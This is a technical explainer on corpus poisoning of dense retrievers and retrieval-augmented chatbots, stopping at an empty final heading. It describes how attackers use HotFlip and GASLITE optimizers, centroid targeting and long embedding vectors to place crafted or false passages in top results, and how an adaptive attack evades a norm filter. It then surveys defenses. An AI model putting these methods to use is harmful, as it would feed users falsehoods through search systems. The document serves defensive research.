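# Hardening dense retrievers against adversarially crafted passages

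## How does a poisoned passage get into a dense retriever's top results?

A dense retriever is a search model that converts texts into vectors, which are lists of several hundred numbers or more, and returns the passages whose vectors are closest to the query's vector. Search engines use such models, and so do chatbots that look up documents before they reply. Many of the collections they search include text that anyone can contribute, such as Wikipedia edits, Reddit posts and web pages. In corpus poisoning, an attacker adds a few passages to such a collection, worded so that the retriever returns them for queries the attacker has targeted. The attacker does not change the retriever itself. Researchers have proposed many defenses against this attack, from retraining the model to reordering its results. Most of them are hard to understand without knowing how the ranking works and how an attacker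 exploits it.

### How a dense retriever ranks passages

Older search engines match words. Their standard formula, BM25, scores a passage by the query words it contains, with more weight for rare words and a correction for passage length. It does badly when question and answer use different vocabulary. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, give the example of a user who asks about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings* when the passage with the answer has the word "villain". Their model, DPR, gets round this with two encoders, both copies of the language model BERT. One maps the question to a vector of 768 numbers, and the other does the same for a passage. With f for the query encoder and g for the passage encoder, the relevance score is the dot product of the two vectors:

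score(q, p) = f(q) · g(p) = |f(q)| × |g(p)| × cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the vectors and the bars stand for their lengths. A passage can therefore score well by pointing in the query's direction or by having a long vector (a large embedding norm). Some retrievers instead use cosine similarity, which is cos θ alone.

The encoders learn by contrast. For each training question the developers supply one passage that answers it (p⁺) and several that do not (p⁻), and adjust the encoders to reduce

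loss = −log [ exp score(q, p⁺) / ( exp score(q, p⁺) + Σ exp score(q, p⁻) ) ]

which pulls a question and its right answer together and pushes the wrong ones away. Wrong answers cost almost nothing to find, because in a batch of 128 questions the other 127 questions' passages will serve. Even the labels turned out to be optional. Izacard, Caron and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised Dense Information Retrieval with Contrastive Learning*, trained a retriever called Contriever on pairs of random excerpts, treating two excerpts from the same document as a match. Contriever uses a single encoder for queries and passages alike, and it has since become a favorite target in poisoning research.

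Both training schemes use passages written for human readers. The loss does not specify where the encoder should embed a string of unrelated words, so an attacker can search for strings whose embeddings are close to query embeddings.

A passage's vector does not depend on the query, so the operator computes every passage vector once and stores them in an index. DPR's index covered 21 million Wikipedia passages of 100 words each. When a query arrives, the system encodes it and looks up the k nearest passage vectors, called the top-k. On Natural Questions, a benchmark of real Google queries with answers in Wikipedia, DPR's top five included a passage containing the answer for 65.2% of questions, compared with 42.9% for BM25.

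A cross-encoder compares the query and passage more closely than a dense retriever does, but it is much slower. It takes both texts as one input and outputs a relevance score for the pair, so it has to run again on every passage for each new query. Engineers therefore use it to reorder a shortlist from a faster first search, as *Passage Re-ranking with BERT* (2019) describes.

The retriever's output often goes to another model. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez et al., 2020) introduced the name "retrieval-augmented generation" for systems that combine retrieved passages with the user's question and have a language model write an answer from both. In these systems, a poisoned passage in the top-k becomes part of the language model's input.

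### Aiming at the middle of many queries

A dense retriever compares two vectors that it computed separately. No step checks whether the passage responds to the question, so the attacker needs only a passage whose vector lies in the right place, and one place can be close to many queries at once. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, built an attack on this observation. The attacker gathers a sample Q of queries like those that users will ask, and searches for the passage a with the highest average score over the sample:

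maximize over a:  (1/|Q|) Σ f(q) · g(a)

The dot product is linear, so a passage's average score across the queries equals its score against the average query vector. If c is that average, called the centroid, the expression becomes c · g(a). *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2024) makes this step explicit, and it also holds for cosine similarity if every query vector has length 1. An attacker can therefore target one point instead of thousands of separate queries. In *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025) targeted centroids rather than individual queries and cut the time to craft a passage from four hours to fifteen minutes on the same hardware.

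The objective does not include the honest passages, so an attacker can optimize it without reading the collection. But a high average score does not guarantee a place in the top-k, which also depends on how well the competing passages score.

An example with two-dimensional vectors shows both points. Three queries have vectors of length 1, at (0.8, 0.6), (1, 0) and (0.8, −0.6). Each has a legitimate passage, also of length 1, that fits it well but not perfectly. The centroid of the queries is about (0.87, 0), so the attacker wants a passage whose vector points in that direction and is as long as possible. Suppose the attacker finds a text whose vector is (2, 0).

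| Query | Its honest passage | Honest score | Crafted passage, dot product | Crafted passage, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 | 1.60 | 0.80 |
| (1, 0) | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.96 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| (0.8, −0.6) | (0.6, −0.8) | 0.96 | 1.60 | 0.80 |

With the dot product, the crafted passage ranks first for all three queries, although for two of them the honest passage is much closer in direction to the query. Its average score is (1.6 + 2.0 + 1.6) / 3 ≈ 1.73, the same as the centroid's dot product with (2, 0). Cosine similarity ignores the crafted passage's extra length. The passage still ranks first for the middle query, because it is closer in direction to that query than the honest passage is. It drops to second for the last query and third for the first, where the middle query's honest passage also ranks above it. With cosine similarity, a system that returned two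 results per query would therefore show the crafted passage for two of the three queries.

If a fourth query is added at (−1, 0), the crafted passage scores −2 for it, and lengthening the passage's vector only lowers that score. Zhong and colleagues handle queries that lie far apart by grouping them with k-means, a standard algorithm that places each point in the group whose mean is nearest, and crafting one passage per group. An attacker who can insert fifty passages makes fifty groups, so each passage has to match only a tighter cluster of queries.

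### Finding words that produce the vector

The attacker can insert only text, not a vector, and no formula converts a chosen vector back into text. Attackers therefore usually use an attack optimizer, a search procedure that edits a passage step by step. The one Zhong and colleagues used is derived from *HotFlip*, which Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) designed to make text classifiers err. In one of their examples, changing a single letter in the word "mood" changed the classifier's label for a news item from World to Science and Technology.

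HotFlip's contribution was to make each edit cheap to choose. Take a passage of 50 tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model works with, and a vocabulary of about 30,000. Testing every possible single replacement would take some 1.5 million runs of the encoder. But inside the encoder each token is itself a vector, and calculus gives the gradient, the direction in which a small change to that vector would raise the passage's score fastest. The gain from putting token w in place of the current token t is then roughly

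(e(w) − e(t)) · gradient

where e(w) and e(t) are the two tokens' input vectors. One forward and one backward pass through the encoder yield an estimate for every replacement at once.

The estimate approximates a curved function with a straight line, so it can be wrong about a change as large as a whole word. Zhong and colleagues therefore use it only to list promising replacements for one randomly chosen position, then run the real encoder on those and keep the best. They start with an ordinary passage from the collection and repeat this step 5,000 times, which leaves little of the original text. For a group of questions about basketball, the result is a jumble that mixes "rookie", "russell", "bull" and "baskets" with words unrelated to the sport.

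Such passages have unnatural wording and, for Contriever, far longer vectors than ordinary passages. Zhong and colleagues suggest that defenses could use both traits, but warn that later attacks might produce fluent text. The search also depends on the gradients of one particular encoder, so passages crafted against one model rarely work on another.

### The first results

Zhong and colleagues tested the attack on five dense retrievers. Two were versions of Contriever, the original and Contriever-ms, which was trained further on MS MARCO, a benchmark of Bing queries and web passages. Two were versions of DPR, one trained on Natural Questions (DPR-nq) and one on several datasets (DPR-mul). The fifth was ANCE, which is trained with hard wrong answers that the model itself retrieves. They used each benchmark's training queries to craft 50-token passages, then added 1, 10 or 50 of these to a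 collection of 2.7 million passages (Natural Questions) or 8.8 million (MS MARCO). They measured the share of unseen test queries for which at least one crafted passage appeared in the top 20 results.

| Benchmark and passages added | Contriever | Contriever-ms | DPR-nq | DPR-mul | ANCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, 1 passage | 84.2% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Natural Questions, 10 passages | 98.1% | 52.5% | 3.8% | 10.6% | 14.7% |
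| Natural Questions, 50 passages | 99.4% | 80.9% | 18.8% | 28.3% | 34.3% |
| MS MARCO, 1 passage | 75.2% | 2.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MS MARCO, 10 passages | 92.2% | 20.9% | 2.6% | 4.7% | 2.3% |
| MS MARCO, 50 passages | 98.6% | 34.9% | 13.9% | 16.3% | 11.6% |

A single poisoned passage among millions was enough to appear in Contriever's top results for most queries. The other four models resisted a single passage but returned poisoned passages more often as the number grew. With 500 passages, every model returned a poisoned passage for at least half of the test queries. This larger attack was tested only on Natural Questions, where 500 passages make up less than 0.02% of the collection.

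The individual figures deserve some caution, because when Li and colleagues reran the original code for their 2025 reproduction, they confirmed the overall picture but not every figure. For Contriever-ms with one passage on Natural Questions, they measured 48.4% where the original table has 0.5%, which they suspect is a typing error. With fifty passages on MS MARCO, they measured 95.3% for the same model rather than 34.9%. For DPR-nq on Natural Questions, they measured 7.0% rather than 18.8%. The contrast between Contriever and DPR still holds, but finer comparisons between models in the table are probably unreliable.

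The passages also worked in collections they were not designed for. Zhong and colleagues took fifty passages crafted against Contriever using Natural Questions and inserted them into other benchmarks. The top-20 rate was 94.1% on FiQA (financial questions), 97.2% on questions from Quora and 90.0% on TREC-COVID (biomedical research). It was lowest on ArguAna, at 69.6%, where the queries are whole arguments.

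On SCIDOCS, a collection of scientific papers, most of the hits came from passages aimed at groups of questions other than the one nearest the test query. When the researchers inserted only the passage for each test query's nearest group, the rate fell from 76.1% to 28.6%. Resemblance between test and training queries therefore probably doesn't explain most of the transfer. The result fits a model in which a long vector scores well against almost any query. All of these transfer results are for Contriever, the weakest of the five retrievers, so they are little evidence of how well passages crafted against DPR or ANCE would transfer.

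Garbled text is a nuisance to a reader but carries no message. In a further test, Zhong and colleagues began each passage with a fixed sentence of conspiracy theory and let the optimizer change only the text after it. The attack's success rate for Contriever on Natural Questions dropped to 11.7% with one passage and 59.6% with ten. The ten-passage rate is still enough to put the sentence before a user within two or three queries.

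Since 2023, many retrievers have been built on large language models rather than BERT. In *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) ran a HotFlip attack with fifty passages against six such models on three benchmarks. Poisoned passages reached the top 20 for 0% to 44% of queries, compared with 89% to 99% for Contriever in the same tests. Newer models are harder to poison this way, but the tests used one optimizer aimed at queries of every kind. An attacker may have a better optimizer or target a narrower set of queries.

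### What the attacker knows

Every attack in this literature assumes that the attacker can add text to the corpus. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) lists the routes: editing Wikipedia, publishing web pages that a crawler will pick up, or adding documents to a company's internal collection as an insider. The paper cites an estimate that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents, far more than any of these attacks needs. The attacks differ in two aspects of what the attacker knows, and a poisoning rate is hard to interpret unless both are stated.

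The difficulty of getting a poisoned passage into the top results depends partly on how much the attacker knows about the queries, and Ben-Tov and Sharif distinguish three cases. In the easiest, the attacker knows the exact query and can devote a passage to it. In the second, the attacker knows only the topic, such as Harry Potter or a certain politician, and works from a sample of questions about it. In the hardest, which Zhong and colleagues tested, the attacker knows almost nothing about the queries and wants the passage to appear for all kinds of them. Ben-Tov and Sharif consider the topic attack the realistic one, since people who push content up search rankings usually care who sees it.

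Zhong and colleagues gave the attacker a sample of real queries even in the hardest setting for the attacker, but a private search service would not share its queries. In their reproduction, Li and colleagues did without the sample and instead crafted passages to target the centroids of passages from the collection. For both versions of Contriever, crafted passages amounting to 0.01% of the collection (about one in ArguAna and six in FiQA) reached the top 20 for more than 80% of queries. The same method had very little effect on DPR.

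Attacks also differ in whether the attacker has the retriever's weights and can compute gradients (white-box) or not (black-box). White-box access is a realistic assumption because operators often use retrievers that anyone can download. Zou and colleagues give the example of Nvidia's ChatRTX, whose default retriever is public.

Black-box attacks vary widely in strength. The weakest kind inserts passages crafted against one model into a collection searched by another. Li and colleagues found in 2026 that this succeeded for fewer than 1% of queries in every pairing they tried. Attacks work much better when the attacker can send texts to the model and read back the vectors. *TROPT* (2026), a software framework for optimizing text, includes a test in which ten passages in a collection of 8 million reached the top results for 72% to 76% of queries about Harry Potter. One of the two attacks tested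 used only a commercial interface, with random trial and error in place of gradients.

An attacker who knows the exact query hardly needs access to the retriever. Zou and colleagues copy the question to the front of the poisoned passage, reasoning that no text resembles a question more than the question itself. When they added five such passages per question on Natural Questions, the passages filled 96% of the top five places.

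The attacker may also know the defense. An adaptive attack is one redesigned with that knowledge, for instance by adding a penalty for whatever property a filter looks for. Stopping the original HotFlip attack is a much easier test of a defense than stopping an adaptive one.

### Being retrieved and being believed

Researchers use "attack success rate" for two different quantities. The first is the poison hit rate, the share of queries with at least one poisoned passage in the top-k. Zhong and colleagues report this rate, Ben-Tov and Sharif call it appeared@k, and *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) uses "attack success" for it. The second is answer attack success, the share of queries for which a language model gives the attacker's answer after reading the retrieved passages. *PoisonedRAG* uses the term in this second sense.

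The two can come apart completely, as an experiment by Zou and colleagues shows. They chose 100 questions, picked a false answer for each, and inserted five passages per question by several methods. The retriever was Contriever, returning five passages, and the language model was Google's PaLM 2. These are the results on Natural Questions:

| Inserted text | Share of top-5 places taken by poisoned passages | Answer attack success |
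|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| Garbled passages by the method of Zhong and colleagues | 99% | 1% |
| A fluent false text without the question | 48% | 69% |
| The question followed by the false text | 96% | 97% |

Garbled passages filled nearly every place and almost never produced the false answer, though they still did harm by pushing out genuine passages that a reader or a model needed. The fluent false text took fewer than half of the places but produced the false answer on more than two thirds of the questions. A defense that halves the number of poisoned passages in the results may therefore fail to prevent most of the wrong answers. Zou and colleagues describe a retrieval condition, that the passage gets into the top-k, and a generation condition, that it then leads the model to the chosen answer. Defenses at the retrieval stage act on the first condition. The poison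 hit rate measures their effect directly, while answer attack success measures it only indirectly, because it also depends on the language model that reads the passages.

Papers also define each quantity differently. Zou and colleagues count a success whenever the attacker's answer appears anywhere in the response. *Divide and Doubt* (2026) also requires the correct answer to be absent, so a response that mentions both counts as a success only under the first definition. Hit rates depend on k, and Zhong and colleagues look at the top 20, while Ben-Tov and Sharif look mostly at the top 10. An attack's hit rate cannot fall as k increases, so a figure at 20 is not comparable with one at 5.

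Studies of defenses also report clean retrieval quality, the retriever's performance on a benchmark without poison, because a retriever that returned random passages would have a very low poison hit rate but be useless. They usually use one of three measures. Recall@k is the share of a query's relevant passages that appear in the top k. MRR, mean reciprocal rank, is the average across queries of one divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, so first place counts as 1 and fourth place as 0.25. nDCG@10 adds up the relevance of the top ten results, with a discount for lower ranks, and divides by the best possible total, so a perfect ordering scores 1.

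## Why are some embedding models easier to poison than others?

In the first HotFlip tests, a single poisoned passage reached the top 20 for most of Contriever's queries and almost none of DPR's. Either DPR is harder to poison, or HotFlip is bad at finding the passages that would poison it. Ben-Tov and Sharif designed their attack, GASLITE, partly to distinguish these explanations. They ran it against nine widely used retrievers and calculated what a perfect optimizer would achieve against each. The models differ greatly in how easily they can be poisoned, and much of the difference seems to come from how a model scores its vectors and how widely it spreads them.

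### What GASLITE adds to HotFlip

GASLITE keeps HotFlip's basic procedure of gradient-guided token replacement. Each passage opens with a fixed sentence carrying the attacker's message, followed by 100 optimized tokens.

HotFlip computes a gradient, changes one token and repeats. GASLITE uses each gradient to revise 20 positions in turn, which avoids most of the compute-intensive backward passes. It also averages the gradient over 50 variants of the passage, each with one random token changed, because the average predicts the effect of a replacement better than a single gradient does.

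The other improvement is that GASLITE discards every candidate whose tokens change when it is converted to text and tokenized again. An optimizer edits tokens, but an attacker can insert only text, which the retriever may split differently. For example, the tokens "di", "se", "rc" and "itia" form "disercitia", which BERT's tokenizer splits into "di", "ser", "cit" and "ia". The retriever then embeds a sequence that the optimizer never scored. Zhong and colleagues assumed that the attacker controls the tokens directly, so their hit rates for HotFlip are probably somewhat higher than a real attack would achieve.

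Ben-Tov and Sharif measured each change's contribution by removing it. They optimized one passage against queries about Harry Potter on the E5 retriever, then counted how many of those same queries returned it in the top ten. The full attack succeeded for 85% of the queries. The rate fell to 81% with one replacement per gradient, 74% without the token check and 71% without the averaging. Crafting a passage took just under an hour on a consumer graphics card.

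### Results for nine retrievers

All nine retrievers are small, with 23 to 125 million parameters. Ben-Tov and Sharif added their adversarial passages to the 8.8 million passages in MS MARCO and counted an attack as successful when one of theirs appeared in the top ten results.

When the attacker knew the exact query, GASLITE produced a passage that ranked first for each of 50 queries on every model. It built each passage by extending an offensive sentence unrelated to the query. The sentence alone never reached the top ten. With the query pasted after it, the sentence reached the top ten for 31% to 96% of queries, depending on the model, and HotFlip's passages did so for 27% to 100%.

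To simulate attackers who know only the topic, the researchers chose eight topics, including vaccines, mortgages, Boston and sandwiches. They gave the attack half of the MS MARCO queries on each topic and tested it on the other half. To simulate attackers who know almost nothing, they gave the attack 25,000 assorted queries and tested it on about 7,000 others.

They also simulated a "perfect" attack, which skips the search for words and places a vector exactly at the centroid of each group of queries, as if some text had produced it. For dot-product models, they set this vector's length to the 99th percentile of the lengths of genuine passage vectors. The result is a reference point rather than a strict ceiling, because a real attack may find longer vectors and k-means does not always find the best groups.

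| Model | Similarity | Clean nDCG@10 | Known topic, 10 passages | Unknown queries, 100 passages | Unknown queries, perfect attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | dot product | 0.206 | 100.0% | 93.6% | 96.1% |
| Contriever-ms | dot product | 0.407 | 99.9% | 53.9% | 62.0% |
| ANCE | dot product | 0.388 | 61.0% | 12.9% | 39.0% |
| mMPNet | dot product | 0.407 | 55.6% | 5.7% | 18.5% |
| Arctic | cosine | 0.418 | 79.0% | 18.6% | 81.1% |
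| E5 | cosine | 0.418 | 70.4% | 9.5% | 47.1% |
| GTR-T5 | cosine | 0.412 | 45.0% | 3.4% | 11.5% |
| MiniLM | cosine | 0.365 | 37.9% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| aMPNet | cosine | 0.397 | 26.5% | 0.5% | 1.1% |

On six of the nine models, ten adversarial passages among 8.8 million were enough to reach the top ten results for most queries about a topic. When Ben-Tov and Sharif tested only the 30% of mortgage queries least similar to the attacker's sample, the hit rate fell from 72% to 59%, so the attack does not depend on test queries that nearly repeat the sample. The attacker may not need real queries, because queries written by a language model sometimes worked about as well.

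Attacks are much harder when the attacker doesn't know the queries. Even with a hundred adversarial passages, the hit rate was between 5% and 20% on four models and below 4% on three. Only the two versions of Contriever had higher hit rates.

Comparing the last two columns shows whether a low attack rate reflects weak optimization or real resistance. On MiniLM and aMPNet, even the perfect attack reaches barely 1% of unknown queries, so a better optimizer aiming at the same centroids would gain almost nothing. On Arctic and E5, GASLITE reaches 18.6% and 9.5%, while the perfect attack reaches 81.1% and 47.1%. Much of these two models' apparent safety comes from the difficulty of finding suitable words, and a better search could remove that protection. The same contrast appears on Natural Questions at higher rates, where GASLITE reaches 45.4% of queries on E5 and the perfect attack 85.1%, compared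 with 3.7% and 5.1% on MiniLM.

MiniLM's resistance has limits too. Ben-Tov and Sharif added the ten Harry Potter passages they had crafted for it to the text of the seven novels. They then loaded the text into Open WebUI, a chat program that uses MiniLM by default. At least one of the passages reached the top three for 13 of 20 questions about Harry's character. The collection was far smaller than MS MARCO, so the poisoned passages had fewer competitors.

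### Long vectors and the dot product

Under a dot product, a long vector can make up for a poor match in direction. Suppose the query has length 1 and two passages compete:

- passage A has length 4 and lies at 60° to the query: 4 × cos 60° = 4 × 0.50 = 2.00
- passage B has length 1.5 and lies at 20° to the query: 1.5 × cos 20° ≈ 1.5 × 0.94 = 1.41

The dot product ranks A first, although B is much closer to the query in direction. Cosine similarity ranks B first, scoring it 0.94 against 0.50 for A. At 60° from the query, A needs a length of only about 2.8 to outrank B under the dot product. At 80° it would need a length of about 8, and at 90° or more no length would be enough.

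Embedding models differ in how much an attacker can lengthen a passage's vector. In their 2025 reproduction of HotFlip, Li and colleagues compared poisoned and ordinary passages in ArguAna. On Contriever, which scores passages by dot product, the poisoned passages had a norm of 8.51, against 1.69 for ordinary ones. At those norms, a poisoned passage whose vector is within about 78° of the query's scores higher than an ordinary passage whose vector points exactly the same way as the query's. On Dragon+, which also uses dot products, the norms were 70.87 and 65.65, so the poisoned vector would have to be within about 22°. HotFlip had very little effect on Dragon+ in that experiment.

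One of GASLITE's known queries shows how much the extra vector length can raise a score. For "Hopalong Cassidy's horse's name", the best benign passage scored 1.97 with Contriever-ms, and the poisoned passage scored 4.29. The query scores only 2.36 against itself, so the poisoned passage outscored even an exact copy of the question, which Zou and colleagues put at the front of their poisoned passages. No passage could do that under cosine similarity, because an exact copy already gets the maximum score of 1.

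Ben-Tov and Sharif's results only partly support their conclusion that dot-product models are more vulnerable than cosine models. Most of the difference comes from the two versions of Contriever. ANCE and mMPNet also use the dot product, and both resisted the topic attack better than Arctic and E5, which use cosine. ANCE ends with layer normalization, which rescales every vector and so probably prevents an attacker from lengthening one much. Ben-Tov and Sharif don't explain why vectors can grow so long in Contriever but are limited in mMPNet.

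The two MPNet models offer a closer comparison because they started from the same pretrained model. The dot-product version had a hit rate of 55.6% on known topics, and the cosine version had 26.5%. They also differ in their later training and in how they condense a text into one vector, so the similarity function may not explain the whole gap.

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) ran attacks with both dot product and cosine similarity in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. The dot product was more vulnerable, especially to white-box attacks. They suggest that an optimizer has a larger space to search when it can change a vector's length as well as its direction. An attacker who already knows the question does not need that larger space. With cosine similarity, the benchmark's default, the black-box attack of Zou and colleagues still produced the false answer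 for 62% of questions on Natural Questions.

### Crowded directions

Cosine similarity ignores vector length, yet results for the cosine models in the table range from 26.5% to 79.0% on known topics. Ben-Tov and Sharif link this variation to anisotropy, the tendency of a model's vectors to cluster in a narrow range of directions.

If a model spread its vectors evenly, two unrelated texts would have a cosine similarity near zero, with a typical magnitude of about 1/√768, or 0.04, in 768 dimensions. MiniLM comes close to this. In the known-query tests, the offensive sentences had an average similarity of 0.016 with unrelated queries on MiniLM, compared with 0.685 on E5. E5 still ranks well because relevant passages score even higher. In one example, the best honest passages scored about 0.9.

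A short calculation shows how crowding could help an attacker. Take n query vectors of length 1 whose average similarity to one another is s. Their centroid c satisfies

|c|² = s + (1 − s)/n

which is close to s when n is large. A passage that points in the centroid's direction has an average similarity of |c| with the queries, so roughly √s. If s is 0.7, one passage has an average similarity of 0.84 with all the queries. If s is 0.02, the average is 0.14.

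Crowding also raises the scores of legitimate passages, so this calculation cannot show whether crowding makes a model easier to poison. An attack succeeds only if the poisoned passage outscores the tenth-best legitimate one.

A hub is a vector that lies close to unusually many others, a property called hubness. GASLITE in effect searches for a text that will act as a hub for the targeted queries. One hub can serve many queries in a crowded space, but an attacker needs more passages in an evenly spread space because the queries cover a wider region. This would also explain why topics are easier to attack than unknown queries, since queries about mortgages occupy a smaller region than queries about everything.

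Models with more crowded embeddings tend to be easier to poison. This is a correlation across only nine models, which also differ in training data, architecture and size, and Ben-Tov and Sharif leave the question of cause to later work. The pattern also has exceptions. Arctic was much easier to poison than GTR-T5, even though unrelated sentences scored 0.166 on Arctic and 0.397 on GTR-T5.

Training data may matter independently of geometry. Contriever is the only one of the nine models not trained on MS MARCO. Its retrieval quality on that dataset without poisoning is about half that of the others, so a poisoned passage faces weaker competition. It was also the only model for which pasting sample queries into a passage was enough to attack a known topic.

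### Can an operator remove the weakness?

The simplest remedy is to choose another model. On MS MARCO, aMPNet's nDCG@10 is only 0.02 below E5's, but the attack's hit rate on known topics is 26.5% against aMPNet and 70.4% against E5. Retrieval quality on a clean corpus is a poor guide to how easy a model is to poison, so an operator comparing retrievers has to test for poisoning separately.

An operator can keep a dot-product model and normalize its embeddings by dividing every stored vector by its length. The dot product then ranks passages exactly as cosine similarity does, so a passage gains no advantage from having a longer vector. This requires no retraining.

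Normalizing vectors doesn't reduce retrieval quality on an unpoisoned corpus if the model was trained with cosine similarity, and it should reduce it little if the model's vectors already have nearly the same length. But a model trained with the dot product may have learned to give more useful passages longer vectors, and normalizing discards that information. Li and colleagues note that developers typically train with the dot product because it does better at retrieving longer passages. The best cosine models in the table match or beat the best dot-product models, so a model can retrieve well with cosine similarity. However, that comparison is between different models, and MS MARCO's passages average only 56 words, so an operator with longer documents should measure recall before and after the switch.

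A milder option limits length without removing it. The operator finds the largest norm among trusted passages and rejects anything longer. Ben-Tov and Sharif tried this on Contriever-ms, and the filter caught the ordinary GASLITE passages. Alongside variants that write more fluent text, they then built an adaptive attack that subtracts a penalty for length from its objective:

maximize over a:  c · g(a) − α |g(a)|

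Here α sets the strength of the penalty. The new passages had much shorter vectors, and after filtering they reached the top ten for 9.6% of queries on known topics. Ben-Tov and Sharif present this as a successful evasion, since the older attacks scored about 0%. But 9.6% is also far below the 99.9% that GASLITE achieved with no filter.

Better optimization would probably raise the 9.6% figure. The perfect attack on Contriever-ms uses vectors short enough to pass the filter, and it reached 62.0% of unknown queries with a hundred passages. Vectors of ordinary length can therefore do great damage if they point in the right direction, and the protection depends on how hard it is to find text whose embedding points that way.

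Norm filters also do little against attacks that don't rely on vector length. Zhang and colleagues found that a norm filter barely changed how often any of 13 attacks succeeded in manipulating the system's answers. Their system ranked passages by cosine similarity, which ignores length, so attackers had no reason to lengthen vectors.

Instead of rejecting long vectors, an operator could shorten them to the permitted maximum, M:

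g′(p) = g(p) × min(1, M / |g(p)|)

If the maximum allowed length M is the largest norm among the genuine passages, shortening longer vectors to M does not change their ranking. The poisoned passage stays in the index, with length M and the direction the attacker chose. Shortening is therefore weaker than rejection against a careless attacker, but it keeps new, legitimate passages that happen to have long vectors.

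Neither measure helps with crowding. To reduce it, Ben-Tov and Sharif suggest training models to spread their embeddings more evenly. Li and colleagues tried this in their 2026 study of retrievers built on large language models, adding a penalty for similarity between documents to a small model, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B. On FiQA, the average similarity between documents fell from 0.801 to 0.139, while nDCG@10 stayed at 0.355. Evidently, a model can spread its vectors far more widely without losing retrieval quality on clean data, at least on that benchmark. The change did not consistently improve robustness to altered queries, such as misspellings and paraphrases. Whether it would make poisoning harder remains an open question.

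### Retrievers built on large language models

In the same 2026 study, Li and colleagues ran their white-box HotFlip attack on six retrievers built on language models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and on two older designs, Contriever-ms and BGE-M3. These are the top-20 hit rates with fifty passages:

| Model | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever-ms | 94.8% | 89.3% | 99.5% |
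| BGE-M3 | 21.2% | 6.1% | 55.0% |
| Linq | 14.8% | 0.7% | 43.8% |
| ReasonEmbed | 11.9% | 10.1% | 24.1% |
| DIVER | 20.7% | 8.4% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 5.2% | 0.3% | 11.0% |
| ReasonIR | 3.8% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| GTE | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

GTE resisted poisoning completely, and ReasonIR almost completely. Linq did well on two benchmarks but returned poisoned passages for 43.8% of queries on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one passage. DIVER, ReasonEmbed and ReasonIR are all designed for queries that require reasoning, but of the three, only ReasonIR was consistently hard to poison.

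Comparing the newer models with Contriever-ms exaggerates how much large language models contribute, since Contriever-ms is the only model in the table that uses the dot product. BGE-M3 is an older design that uses cosine similarity, and its rates are much closer to those of the newer models. Within one family, larger models do seem harder to poison. On HotpotQA, the hit rate fell from 25.1% for the smallest Qwen3 model to 11.0% for the largest, although on Natural Questions the middle-sized model did slightly better than the largest.

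Li and colleagues also tested whether hit rate was linked to crowding, measured by the average similarity between passages. They left out Contriever-ms because its long vectors would distort the comparison. On MS MARCO, the correlation across the remaining seven models was strong (r = 0.91), but four of them had hit rates below 1%, so the result depends heavily on the other three. They reported no significant correlation on the other two benchmarks. A second measure, of how evenly a model uses its dimensions, showed no reliable relationship with poisoning.

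These rates all come from HotFlip, a weaker attack than GASLITE. Ben-Tov and Sharif ran GASLITE on two retrievers built on language models, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B and the 1.5-billion-parameter Stella. When the attacker knew the query, the poisoned passage always reached the top ten and ranked first 96% of the time. When the attacker knew the topic and inserted ten passages, the hit rate averaged 43.0% for Qwen3 and 20.3% for Stella. Qwen3's rate ranged from 26% for iPhones to 74% for Harry Potter. These results are similar to those for the smaller cosine models, so changing the architecture has not removed the problem.

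GTE's 0% is the study's most striking result and the hardest to interpret. It could mean that GTE's embedding space is hard to poison or that HotFlip searches badly on this model, and a perfect attack would help to tell which. Li and colleagues tested whether the cause might be GTE's attention mechanism, which lets each token draw on the words before and after it. They converted the small Qwen3 model to work the same way and found no consistent improvement in robustness, though they caution that the conversion may need far more training than they gave it. GTE's developers have not published the details of its training, so other developers cannot yet copy whatever makes it resistant.

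## Does adversarial training make a retriever harder to poison?

Adversarial training changes the encoder itself, whereas choosing another model or similarity score uses an encoder as its developers trained it. The developer runs an attack during training, adds the resulting passages as wrong answers, and trains the model to rank them low. This is one of the most effective defenses for image and text classifiers, but the evidence for dense retrievers is much weaker. Most of the measured gains are against attacks that edit existing passages. In two tests with inserted passages, one retriever became slightly more resistant and the other showed no consistent improvement.

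### A minimization with an attack inside it

Ordinary training lowers the contrastive loss on whatever wrong answers the developer supplies. Adversarial training looks for the worst wrong answer first:

minimize over θ:  average over (q, p⁺) of [ max over a in A:  loss(θ; q, p⁺, a) ]

Here θ stands for the encoder's weights, a for a poisoned passage and A for the set of passages the attacker could write. The inner step plays the attacker's part and finds the passage that raises the loss most. The outer step adjusts the weights to lower the loss on that passage. The loss is the usual one with an extra term in the denominator:

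loss = −log [ exp s(q, p⁺) / ( exp s(q, p⁺) + Σ exp s(q, p⁻) + exp s(q, a) ) ]

where s is the relevance score and the sum covers the ordinary wrong answers. No one can solve the inner problem exactly, so developers use an attack optimizer and accept the best passage it finds.

How much adversarial training can achieve depends on the set A. With images, researchers usually allow only tiny changes. *Demotivate adversarial defense in remote sensing* (2021), for instance, limits them to 2 brightness levels out of 255 per pixel. A model can learn to give the same output across such a small range of changes. Research on search models often sets a similar limit, such as allowing only a few words of an existing passage to be replaced with synonyms.

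In corpus poisoning, the attacker writes a new passage and can use any words, rather than making small edits to an existing one. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are about 10²²⁴ possible passages of 50 tokens, and training can cover only a tiny fraction of them. Success against small edits is therefore weak evidence that adversarial training will work against poisoning.

### One training step

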